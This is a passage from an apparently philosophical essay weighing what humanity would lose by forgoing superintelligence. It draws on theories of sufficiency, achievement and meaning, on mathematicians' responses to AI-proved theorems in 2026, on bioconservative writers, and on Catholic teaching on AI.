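Under this proposal, a human-scale life does not require freezing technology at a particular year. If AI tools could cure most diseases and end poverty, people could gain much of what they hope for from superintelligence while continuing to run their own societies. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that humanity can have all the benefits of AI without the risks if AI remains a human tool. This is a strong claim, since Bostrom expects superintelligence to accelerate medicine enormously, and tools that help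 human scientists might take much longer to achieve the same results.

Aguirre does not argue for forgoing superintelligence forever. He writes that humanity should avoid replacing itself with machines "at least for a while!", and in the conclusion of Keep the Future Human he leaves open the option of going further after a global dialogue and with strong safety guarantees. Someone who accepts the curtailed-potential charge could therefore support his proposal as a long pause. But if people lived well with AI tools for several centuries, they might decide they didn't need to go further.

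### Disease, poverty and early death

Anyone who defends the human condition has to remember that it includes death and suffering. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies in his 2026 paper that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it. He also points to the widespread suffering of humans and animals.

This is a strong objection to accepting the world of 2010, when hundreds of millions of people were hungry. But the sufficiency view does not imply that everyone already has enough. A child who dies of malaria has not had enough life, and it would be perverse to tell her parents that life is valuable because it is finite. Defenders of the view should therefore aim for a better human-scale world, in which nearly everyone can expect about eighty healthy years. H.F. came close to this position in the comments, suggesting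 that society should aim for seventy or eighty years of life and health for each person.

People who care about sufficiency have a strong reason to help those who have too little. The sufficiency view could therefore favour building superintelligence if it were safe enough and nothing else could lift those people out of poverty and disease. The view supports forgoing superintelligence only if ordinary progress, perhaps with AI tools like those Aguirre describes, could give most people enough.

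The good conditions would also have to last. One commenter pointed out that apparently stable empires have collapsed after a few hundred years, and another feared a nuclear war every two centuries. H.F. answered that collapse is not extinction and that societies have recovered before. But each collapse would leave many people with far less than enough, and a history full of collapses would not be the long and just history that the sufficiency view describes.

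### Contentment and adaptation

People who say eighty years are enough may have come to terms with what they cannot change. Parents once expected to bury some of their children, and religion and philosophy offered them ways to accept it. When medicine made such deaths rare, few people thought family life had lost something valuable. An article in the magazine Cryonics (1991) makes a related complaint about ageing and death, and calls philosophers such as Williams "apologists for death".

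The origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false, and Williams and Nussbaum give arguments that we can assess without asking whether they had accepted death. However, those arguments are weak objections to a much longer but finite life, so anyone who thinks eighty years are enough has to rely heavily on how satisfied people feel. That feeling is poor evidence because people may have adapted to the lifespan they expect. If a safe treatment offered another century of health, many people who now call a normal lifespan enough would probably take it.

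Adaptation is a much less plausible explanation of why people don't mourn an empty galaxy than of why they accept ageing and death. Ageing and the deaths of friends are painful, and people need some way to live with them. The absence of 10⁵² strangers has never hurt anyone, so nobody has had to learn to live with it. The sufficiency view is therefore more convincing about the number of people than about the length of their lives, and Bostrom's largest estimate of the loss consists almost entirely of additional people.

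Totalists can answer that we are indifferent because we fail to imagine such large numbers. People do often respond weakly to large numbers, even of real victims. But when an earthquake kills a hundred thousand people instead of a thousand, we can correct our reaction by remembering that each additional victim lost a life. We could make the same correction for people who never exist only if we already accepted that their absence is a loss.

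## Achievement and meaning when machines do everything better

On the sufficiency view, absorbing work is one of the things that make an ordinary life good, and superintelligence would add little to such a life. A related but stronger argument is that even a perfectly safe superintelligence whose benefits everyone shared might take away something people already have, because machines that did everything better would leave people with nothing important to do.

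### Achievement, meaning and the experience machine

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, introduces her book *Achievement* with examples such as running a marathon and writing a novel. In her theory, every achievement has a process and a product, such as the months of writing and the finished novel. The process must be difficult and must competently cause the product. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), John Danaher's philosophy blog, illustrates the second condition with a lottery. The winner has gone through a process by buying a ticket, and winning is exceptionally hard to do, but nobody calls it an achievement because it is luck.

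Bradford calls a process difficult if it takes a great deal of effort, and competent, roughly, if the person understands what they are doing. She thinks achievements are valuable largely because they exercise the will and reason. An achievement can therefore be valuable even if its product is worthless, though a valuable product makes the achievement better.

None of this depends on what machines can do. Cars are faster than runners, but a marathon takes as much effort as it did before cars. A critic who wants to object to superintelligence has to add that the purpose of the effort matters.

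In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that a life is meaningful if the person is actively engaged in projects that she loves and that are worth loving. In the Greek myth, Sisyphus has to roll a stone up a hill forever. If the gods gave him a drug that made him love the work, he would be happy, but Wolf doubts that this would make his life meaningful, because rolling the stone does no good.

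Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an "experience machine", in which a person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and feels as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in the machine because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. Researchers have since tested this prediction with surveys. He also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. He thought the most disturbing thing about such machines is that they live our lives for us.

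Superintelligence would be closer to the result machine. The novel would exist and the disease would be gone, but no person would have written the novel or cured the disease.

### Why it matters to be needed

Suppose a village doctor drives over a mountain at night because a patient will die without her. Now suppose a machine could reach the patient sooner and treat him better. The road is just as steep and the doctor just as skilled, but the patient no longer needs her, so she would be taking a risk for nothing if she drove anyway.

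The argument against superintelligence extends this to everything people do.

1. Many worthwhile activities owe part of their worth to the fact that other people need someone to do them.
2. People need someone to do a task only if things would go worse otherwise.
3. A superintelligence could do any task at least as well as a person, at almost no cost.
4. With superintelligence, therefore, nothing would go worse if people stopped, and their activities would lose that part of their worth.

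One objection is that few individuals have ever been indispensable. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, so the world would have had it even if one of them hadn't, yet both achieved something great. A defender can answer that somebody still had to do the work, and that if every seventeenth-century mathematician had abandoned the subject, there would have been no calculus. With superintelligence, theorems would still be proved even if no human ever did mathematics again.

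The first step is easy to overstate, because activities vary greatly in how much of their worth comes from other people's need for them. That need may account for most of the worth of emergency medicine, but it accounts for very little of the worth of singing in a choir.

### A theorem that took six years

Danaher and his fellow philosopher Sven Nyholm call losses of this kind at work "achievement gaps". *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, calls these the reverse of responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. In an achievement gap, something good happens and nobody deserves much credit. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the output, the person's part in causing it, the effort and time she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily.

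Suppose a mathematician needs six years to prove a conjecture that an AI system could prove in minutes. How much she achieves depends on who uses the system and when.

| Use of the system | What the world gets from Mira | What Mira does | Cost to Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks it | A proof, six years later than necessary | Finds the whole proof | Six years |
| A company asks it in her fifth year and publishes the answer | Little, unless her unfinished approach contains new ideas | Finds most of a proof | Five years |
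| Mira asks it in her first month | A proof, almost six years sooner | Chooses the question and checks the answer | A few weeks |

If nobody asks the system, Mira meets all of Bradford's conditions and gives the world a new theorem. But the world lacked it only because nobody had typed in the question, and that may keep bothering her. If a company asks the system first, she has spent five years on a theorem nobody is waiting for. If she asks it herself, the world benefits most but she achieves least. She acts voluntarily in every case, though a university that rewards speed may leave her little choice about using the system.

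The reply to Danaher and Nyholm endorses their general concern about automation but argues that their claim about gaps is far less worrying, because it rests on several ambiguities. The two kinds of gap also differ in that someone hurt by a machine has a grievance when nobody is to blame, whereas there is no victim when a machine proves a theorem and nobody earns credit. Mira's five years are a real loss to her, but runners-up have always suffered such losses, and we don't usually prevent them by forbidding others to come first.

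Automation removes some achievements but can also create others, since someone has to pick the problems, interpret the proofs and explain them to students. It isn't clear whether the systems of 2026 will raise or lower the total. But a superintelligence would be better than people at these tasks too.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Real mathematicians are now in something like Mira's position. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and the organisation that runs it declared the tier saturated. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports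 that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Many of these results have not been verified by anyone outside OpenAI. A representative said the company had published about half of them without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But if the results hold up, some are major. In a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal".

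Twenty-five winners of that medal had already published a protest on 11 September, after OpenAI said it had solved another famous problem. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, said that airdropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*). Terence Tao, another signatory, argues that people working slowly on proofs also develop expertise, discover new directions and record instructive dead ends, and that AI-assisted proofs lose these benefits (as summarised in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*).

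These remarks claim that people who skip the struggle will understand less mathematics, and that the struggle has a worth of its own. The medallists rely mainly on the first claim, which depends on what machines can't yet do. The postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and go no further. If a superintelligence could teach every student better than any professor and point out every fruitful new question, people might understand far more than they do today, and only the second claim would still hold.

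Mathematicians disagree about the second claim partly because they want different things from their work. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from people who mainly want to solve problems to people who mainly want to understand. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand that topic much better. This supports the medallists' point that people learn from problems they can't solve. But Gowers doesn't want to tell mathematicians who love solving problems, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

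His own group in Cambridge has also lost one of its main motivations. It tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it, but language models can now prove interesting theorems without any such insight. He still finds the question of how humans do it interesting and valuable. His reaction fits the argument about being needed quite well, because the work has lost only part of its worth.

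Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who wrote the other response published by Proofs and Prompts, denies there is much to mourn. Sailors once needed great ingenuity to find their longitude, which satellites now do for them. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he thinks we have learned something about the problems. But sailors wanted to know where they were, so the comparison works less well for people who wanted to find a proof themselves rather than just have one.

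Doğan argues, more awkwardly for the protesters, that universities and journals rewarded people for producing papers long before AI arrived, so it is strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) suggest that if mathematicians can't separate the worth of their work from producing results and demonstrating ability, the problem may be how they think about the work.

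Students and young researchers have the most at stake. In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) answers an undergraduate who once wanted an academic career and is now at a loss. He advises the student to keep calm and carry on studying. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University thinks the October release wiped out the whole research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, is more hopeful and expects more jobs that need doing than people to do them, in mathematics and everywhere else.

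Much of this distress concerns salaries, credit and years of wasted preparation. These harms are serious, but employers and universities could remedy many of them, for example by paying people to explain proofs. Distress during a sudden change is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians' lives would still be worse after everyone had adjusted.

### Difficulty by choice

A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, and people still climb the mountain. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), would have called the climb a game. He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but won't carry it there by hand, because then he wouldn't be playing golf.

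Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and computers hold the answer to every scientific question. One inhabitant longs to build houses and another to make discoveries. Each can do so, provided they treat carpentry or science as a game. The scientist avoids looking up the answers, just as a keen crossword solver would.

Thomas Hurka's article *Games and the Good* (2006) explains why such a life could be good. The rules of a game make success difficult, and succeeding at difficult things is valuable. Players also accept the rules partly because they want the difficulty, so they choose a good activity for the feature that makes it good. Since the goal is trivial, the value lies entirely in the process. On this account, Mira could go on proving theorems after the machines had proved them all, and her proofs would be worth about as much as great games of chess.

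Danaher defends a life of play in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks work is bad for most people and would be glad to see machines take it over. People could then devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits that still develop skill, virtue and friendship. Unlike life in Nozick's experience machine, such a life need not involve deception, since someone who wins a chess tournament, for example, has really beaten the other players.

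But play seems to lack the value of meeting a real need. Compare two surgeons who perform equally difficult operations, one on a dying child and the other in a perfect simulator. Hurka can say that both have achieved something. Still, the surgeon who saves the child has done something far more worthwhile, and only the simulated operation would be possible in Suits's utopia. Suits recognized this problem. At the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians decide that a life spent playing games is not worth living, and start to persuade themselves that people need the houses they build.

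### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and no human can now compete with the best programs. People still play chess, and the website Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022. People evidently care about what a human can do unaided, since spectators watch grandmasters even though a phone could find better moves, and tournaments punish players who secretly consult one.

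Go provides more detailed evidence. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

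Players also became more original. After AlphaGo, the first move in a game to produce a sequence never seen before in the researchers' records tended to come earlier than the previous trend would predict. These novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality before AlphaGo, but only about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

Shin and colleagues give several reasons to think that memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain the players' improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of openings no longer match any recorded game by move 21, which makes memorisation impractical. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's line of play.

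This is good evidence that human skill can grow after machines overtake it. But it comes from comparing periods rather than from an experiment, so other changes after 2016 may have contributed. It also doesn't measure whether people find playing worthwhile. Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise that he must study Go more, but in November 2019 he retired, telling reporters that even if he became the number one he would not be at the top.

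Chess and Go are also the easiest cases for the defenders of play, because they were games before machines could play them, and nobody needed their results. A mathematician or a doctor whose work became a game would lose the purpose of producing results that people need.

### What only a particular person can do

Bostrom considers the loss of purpose at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes a world in which people no longer need jobs from one in which they no longer need to make any effort. In the second world, much of what people do with their free time loses its point too. People have less reason to exercise if a drug keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would raise their children better.

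He then asks what would survive. People could still feel pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or truth. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as people do in games. He also thinks some real purposes would remain, because of people's ties to one another and to their traditions.

These ties are a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do every task at least as well as a person. If a boy wants his father to watch him play football, a machine can't do it for the father. A widow who promised to tend her husband's grave doesn't keep her promise by sending a robot. In such cases, a particular person has to do the task. More people might come to value such things if machines did everything else. But a machine that was a more amusing and patient friend than any human could also weaken these ties.

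Most purposes of this kind are smaller than curing a disease or ending a war. But most people have never done anything so grand, and many have felt needed mainly by their families and friends. They would lose less to superintelligence than an ambitious scientist would.

### Weighing achievement against cured disease

It would be grotesque for a cancer researcher to hope that nobody else finds a cure before she does. Her work matters because people are dying, and she should be glad if they stop dying. We regard our need for oncologists as one of the bad things about cancer. The value of being needed is therefore no good reason to preserve the evils that make people need help.

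In Bostrom's model for people now alive, losing some percentage of the quality of every year after the launch is as bad for them as the same percentage chance of dying in the launch. The highest acceptable risks from the earlier calculations are therefore also the largest acceptable losses of quality if the launch is completely safe.

If superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years, then even with discounting, the loss of achievement would outweigh the gain only if it removed nearly half of what makes life good. A loss that large is hard to believe, since love, friendship, play and beauty would all remain, and many retired people live well without a career. But if ordinary medicine would provide most of the extra years anyway, and superintelligence would add only five more, losing more than about 3% of what makes life good would outweigh the gain, and people might reasonably prefer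 a world where they are still needed.

These figures treat achievement as one good among others. Someone could instead think that a life without real purpose has little worth, however long and pleasant. That person would also have to conclude that the lives of small children and many severely disabled people have little worth, which is a strong reason to doubt the claim.

### Forgoing superintelligence or restraining its use

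To conclude that humanity loses little by forgoing superintelligence, a person who values achievement must also reject the total view's way of adding up lives. Even if every life in a settled universe were only a tenth as good because nobody needed anyone, Bostrom's 10⁵² lives would still be worth as much as 10⁵¹ lives at full value. Digital minds might also have difficult projects of their own.

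Restraint in using machines could protect much of what is at stake with less sacrifice. Society could let machines cure diseases, because dying patients can't wait for human researchers to do it. Theorems in pure mathematics can often wait, so society could keep machines away from some open problems, at least until people have had a long time to work on them. This would still involve some loss, because science and technology draw on mathematics in ways that nobody can fully predict.

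Mathematicians are already proposing limits. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has said AI companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models, according to The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. In Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’*, Tao calls for more human-centred training, stronger oral examinations and more use of AI to find new patterns. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, explains in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI.

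Personal abstention like Scholze's protects the experience of working something out, but a company could still publish the theorem first, and limits on publication would need broad agreement. A safe superintelligence might help by withholding answers that people wanted to find for themselves, as a good teacher does. People would still know that they could get the answer by asking, and some would feel like the utopians in the Grasshopper's vision.

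Forgoing superintelligence would not avoid this problem if humanity did it to keep human effort necessary. The machine that could give the answer would not exist, but humanity would still be rejecting an efficient means so that the work stays difficult, which is what Suits thought players of games do. All of science and medicine would become a kind of game, and patients would die because of a restriction they never agreed to.

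The case is different if humanity forgoes superintelligence because the risk is too high. A doctor in that world treats her patients because no acceptable alternative exists, and their need for her is as real as it is today. Someone who already has a good reason to forgo superintelligence can therefore count human achievement as a further benefit.

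## Giftedness, humility and the defence of human nature

Some opponents of superintelligence would reject it even if it were safe and left people with plenty to do, because they distrust the wish to escape the limits of being human. Most of their arguments come from bioconservatives, who oppose technologies that would replace or deeply alter human nature. Many bioconservatives worked out their views around 2000, in debates about cloning and genetic engineering. *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, in The New Atlantis, describes how the pro-life movement in the United States joined conservatives who worried more about the general culture.

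Engineers could build a superintelligence without changing anyone's genes, so arguments about what happens to a person whom others have redesigned may not apply to it. But arguments about the desire for control may apply more strongly than they do to genetic engineering. The arguments also have different implications for the curtailed-potential charge. Some imply that humanity would miss little of value without superintelligence. Others imply only that we lack the right or the wisdom to pursue it, even if humanity might miss a great deal as a result.

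### Life as a gift

The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case against Perfection*, objects to genetic enhancement because it expresses a "drive to mastery", a wish to remake nature to suit our purposes. He thinks this wish makes it harder to appreciate our talents as gifts, which we did not make and do not fully own. His main example is parenthood. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we don't choose our children, so parents learn to love someone whose qualities they could not predict.

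A project to build a machine that could cure every disease and run the economy looks like the drive to mastery that Sandel criticizes, on the largest possible scale. But he does not object to ordinary medicine, which restores health rather than perfecting people, so his argument does not seem to forbid using superintelligence only to cure cancer. The argument is much stronger against using it to redesign human beings.

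Safety research complicates the analogy with parents, because developers want to choose a superintelligence's goals as precisely as they can, and Sandel thinks parents should not choose a child's traits that way. If the machine were only a tool, choosing its goals would be no more arrogant than designing a bridge, but if it had feelings and deserved some of the acceptance we owe to children, the safest way to build it might also be the most domineering.

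Someone who accepts Sandel's argument can admit that mastery would make people healthier and richer and still think that we should not pursue it, so the argument does not show that humanity would lose little by forgoing superintelligence. A totalist will answer that 10⁵² good lives far outweigh a bad attitude, and Sandel's defenders have to deny that attitudes and lives can be weighed against each other.

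### Repugnance and the spread of technique

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) calls for a ban on human cloning. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), he describes repugnance as "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples include incest between consenting adults and eating human flesh. Few people can fully explain why these acts horrify them, but Kass thinks this doesn't make their horror suspect.

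BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports that critics ridicule this argument as an appeal to irrational disgust and want public policy to rest on reason. They have a strong case from history, since many people once felt disgust at interracial marriage, and that disgust contained no wisdom. Kass made a more modest claim in an interview reposted in The Aquila Report's *Leon Kass*, calling repugnance a wake-up call that contains "the germ of insight". On this version, disgust gives us a reason to look more closely at something, but we can't know from the disgust alone what we will find.

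This does little to settle whether to build superintelligence. People may recoil from a robot that pretends to love a child, but the idea of a superhuman scientist probably causes more fear than disgust. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so any disgust would be a reaction to stories about one.

Another of Kass's arguments applies more directly. In First Things' *An Interview with Leon Kass*, he describes a "technological disposition" to believe that people can master all of life through technique, including marital problems and grief. He thinks this disposition eventually threatens what matters, such as family life, worship and self-government. If he is right, some of the supposed benefits of superintelligence would be losses. For example, a couple who let a machine manage their marriage might quarrel less but lose part of what makes it a marriage. However, the argument applies only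 to goods that technique would spoil, so forgoing superintelligence could still mean losing other goods, such as a malaria vaccine.

Kass also favours one kind of control, that of citizens over their tools. In his testimony for a cloning ban, published with the essay *Preventing a Brave New World*, he welcomed the bill partly because it would give people some control over technologies that threaten a "post-human" future. A lasting ban on superintelligence would require such control on a vast scale.

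### Equality and autonomy

Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) defends human nature as the basis of equal rights. People differ greatly in strength and intelligence, so if we owe them all the same basic respect, it must be because of something they share, which Fukuyama calls "Factor X". He identifies it with the way qualities such as reason, language and emotion come together in a human being, rather than with any one of them alone. He fears that if rich parents could engineer a different combination for their children, people would stop believing in human equality and an engineered class might claim the right to rule.

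Superintelligence would not change Factor X. It might not even create a new hierarchy among humans, since everyone would be inferior to it, much as chess programs beat every grandmaster without making any of them less of a person. The danger to equality would come from unequal control, because a small group that commanded a superintelligence could dominate everyone else without being biologically different from them. That danger is a good reason to share control of superintelligence, or not to build it until somebody knows how to share it. It doesn't reduce the possible gains, although someone who thinks equality is part of a good future will count its loss against them.

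In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas worries that selecting a child's genes could undermine her autonomy. A daughter can argue with her parents about how they raised her and, as an adult, reject much of what they taught her, but she can't reject the genes they selected in the same way. Habermas thinks this would make it harder for her to see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thinks it would create a permanent inequality, because she could never change places with her designers.

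The closest parallel for superintelligence is a machine that shapes education and politics so thoroughly that later generations can't effectively question it. Their relation to its makers would be much like the engineered daughter's relation to her parents. Habermas's reasoning gives us grounds to reject such a machine even if it made those generations happy, so we might be giving up something good by rejecting it. The same reasoning counts against some bans, such as a treaty that nobody could ever repeal, because its makers would also be deciding for people who had no say.

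### Goods that belong to a species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar comes closest to denying that there is a loss. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts moderate human enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise human abilities far beyond anything now possible. He argues that some values are relative to a species. An experience that one species rightly treasures may have no value for another, so humans can reasonably prefer a human life even if posthumans would be right to prefer theirs.

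Suppose a superintelligence could enjoy patterns in eleven dimensions as we enjoy music. On Agar's view, we have no more reason to regret missing this than a cat has to regret never reading a novel. A totalist replies that the enjoyment counts no matter who has it. To resist this, a defender of Agar has to deny that human and posthuman goods can be added together from any neutral standpoint.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, challenge this view with two comparisons. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, and would have been wrong to assume it was missing nothing. They also point out that children's minds change profoundly as they grow up, but nobody thinks this is bad for them.

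A defender of Agar can answer that a child grows into the kind of being her parents already are, so they know what she will gain. The story about the tribe also fits superintelligence less well than enhancement. In a closer version, the tribe would debate whether to create a much cleverer species to live alongside it. The tribe would have good reason to worry, since modern humans are the only members of the human lineage still alive.

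Even if Agar is right about species, much of the loss remains. A cure for dementia is good by ordinary human standards, and the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's estimate are those of emulated human brains, which would presumably care about friendship and music as we do. Agar doubts that such minds would be conscious, and argues that people who upload themselves risk dying. That objection is about consciousness, however, and it would remove most of the loss on the total view too.

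### Jonas on forecasts of disaster

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), Hans Jonas proposed that when we make decisions about powerful technology and humanity itself is at stake, we should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones.

1. Modern technology has enormous long-term effects that nobody can reliably predict.
2. If humanity destroys itself, it can't learn from the mistake.
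3. Humanity has to survive, but it doesn't have to become better off than it is.
4. Nobody may therefore stake humanity's existence, or what makes life genuinely human, on a hope of improvement.

Jonas would refuse to risk extinction however large the possible gain, because he thinks nobody has the right to take that risk. So he can grant that forgoing superintelligence loses something immense. Maximising expected value, by contrast, can on the total view justify risking extinction for a tiny chance of 10⁵² good lives.

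Jonas allowed people to risk everything if this was the only way to prevent an even worse disaster. Bostrom's argument about survival concerns exactly this situation. If engineered diseases are likely to wipe out humanity unless a superintelligence stops them, the forecast is bad whether or not we build one, and Jonas's rule no longer favours either choice.

The rule also needs a standard for which forecasts deserve attention, since an imaginative person can predict a catastrophe from any invention. This is less of a problem than usual for superintelligence, because many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously. But as safety improves, a forecast of extinction may become as far-fetched as the fear that an ordinary vaccine will kill everyone. Jonas would then have to rely on the other half of his rule, which protects genuinely human life, and explain what superintelligence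 would take from such a life.

### Relinquishment

Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a similar argument to a much wider audience in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He came to believe that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, because the products of these technologies might copy themselves and spread out of control. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting certain kinds of research whose results would be too dangerous. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, says Joy called for a broader public debate and raised the possibility that scientists might give up such work voluntarily.

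Joy's objection is that humanity can't handle these technologies safely. He could accept every optimistic estimate of their benefits and still recommend giving them up. His critics mostly answered that nobody could give them up. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismisses Joy's idea of relinquishment as unrealistic. These replies may be right about politics, but they don't address what humanity would lose by holding back.

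Bill McKibben's *Enough* (2003) adds a claim about value that Joy's argument did not need. McKibben, an environmental writer, argues that people in rich countries already have enough power over nature to live well, and that more power over themselves would deprive their lives of meaning. He says, for example, that a marathon runner whose parents had bought her genes for endurance could not know how much of the achievement was hers.

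This is a version of the sufficiency view, and it denies that forgoing more technology is a great loss. But the example of the runner depends on changes to her body, so McKibben's case against genetic engineering is stronger than any case against machines that we can build from it.

McKibben also thinks that societies can decide to stop. His examples include the Amish, who judge new technologies by their effect on the community, and Japan, which largely gave up firearms in the seventeenth century. Japan returned to them in the nineteenth, when foreign warships appeared off its coast. Its restraint had lasted some two hundred years, which is long for a society but very short compared with the billion years that humanity might spend on a plateau.

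### What religious leaders have opposed

The Catholic Church has drawn on several of these ideas in its recent statements about AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, presents human intelligence as a gift from God and an essential part of how people are made in God's image. It also recalls the biblical command to "till" and "keep" the earth, so believers who treat intelligence as a gift are supposed to use it as well as protect it.

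The Vatican's note on AI asks people to judge individual applications by whether they promote human dignity and the common good. 9Colonne's *The Vatican speaks out* summarises the note as saying that people should not treat AI as a person or a god, and should use it only to complement human intelligence. This rules out handing human judgment over to a superintelligence, but it limits how people use AI and does not ban building it.

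Pope Leo XIV took a similar line in December 2025, when he told a conference that human beings are called to be "co-workers in the work of creation" (quoted in Brookings, *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight*). In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) discusses transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that understand progress as overcoming human limits (CommBox, *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*). Leo answers that limits are part of what makes us human, not defects to eliminate, and he finds the authentically "more than human" in divine grace.

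This is the most direct religious answer to the charge that forgoing superintelligence curtails human potential. If people reach their highest fulfilment through God, they don't need superintelligence for it, and they can live with a technological plateau without missing anything essential. The answer is only as convincing as the theology behind it. People who accept it still have reason to want cures for disease, because the Church has never held that illness should be left untreated.

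Another claim in the encyclical would shrink the loss far more. Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* quotes Leo as writing that artificial intelligences "do not undergo experiences" and feel neither joy nor pain. If this were true of every possible machine, digital minds could have no welfare, and Bostrom's largest estimate would drop from 10⁵² lives to the 10³² that biological humans might live. There would also be no danger of digital minds suffering. But Leo is describing AI as he understands it today, and many philosophers think a sufficiently detailed brain emulation would be conscious.

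Leo also calls for people to "disarm" AI, meaning to prevent it from dominating humanity, not to reject it. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* stresses that neither he nor the Church opposes technological progress. His position clearly excludes a superintelligence that rules over people but seems to leave room for one that people control.

His later remarks have dealt more with that question of control. In August 2026, according to TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, he asked whether people would be able to control these machines or would become victims of their own inventions. In September, according to 24 Chasa's *Папа Лъв XIV призова опасенията за изкуствения интелект да се приемат сериозно*, he told reporters that experts' fears of AI escaping control were not fake news and that people should discuss and act on them. He added that he was relatively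 optimistic about finding solutions. The Catholic theologian Charles Camosy goes further in National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?*, saying that the survival of humanity is at stake and that powerful autonomous AI should be taken at least as seriously as nuclear weapons.

The main interfaith text, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which leaders of several other religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024, sets out principles for designing and using AI, such as transparency and accountability. It does not address whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which some religious leaders signed along with many scientists, calls for a prohibition. But the prohibition could be lifted once there is strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so the signatories are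 not asking humanity to forgo it permanently.

### The reversal test

Many of these writers hold that humanity should not go far beyond its present condition. Bostrom and Ord suspect that such judgments often come from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

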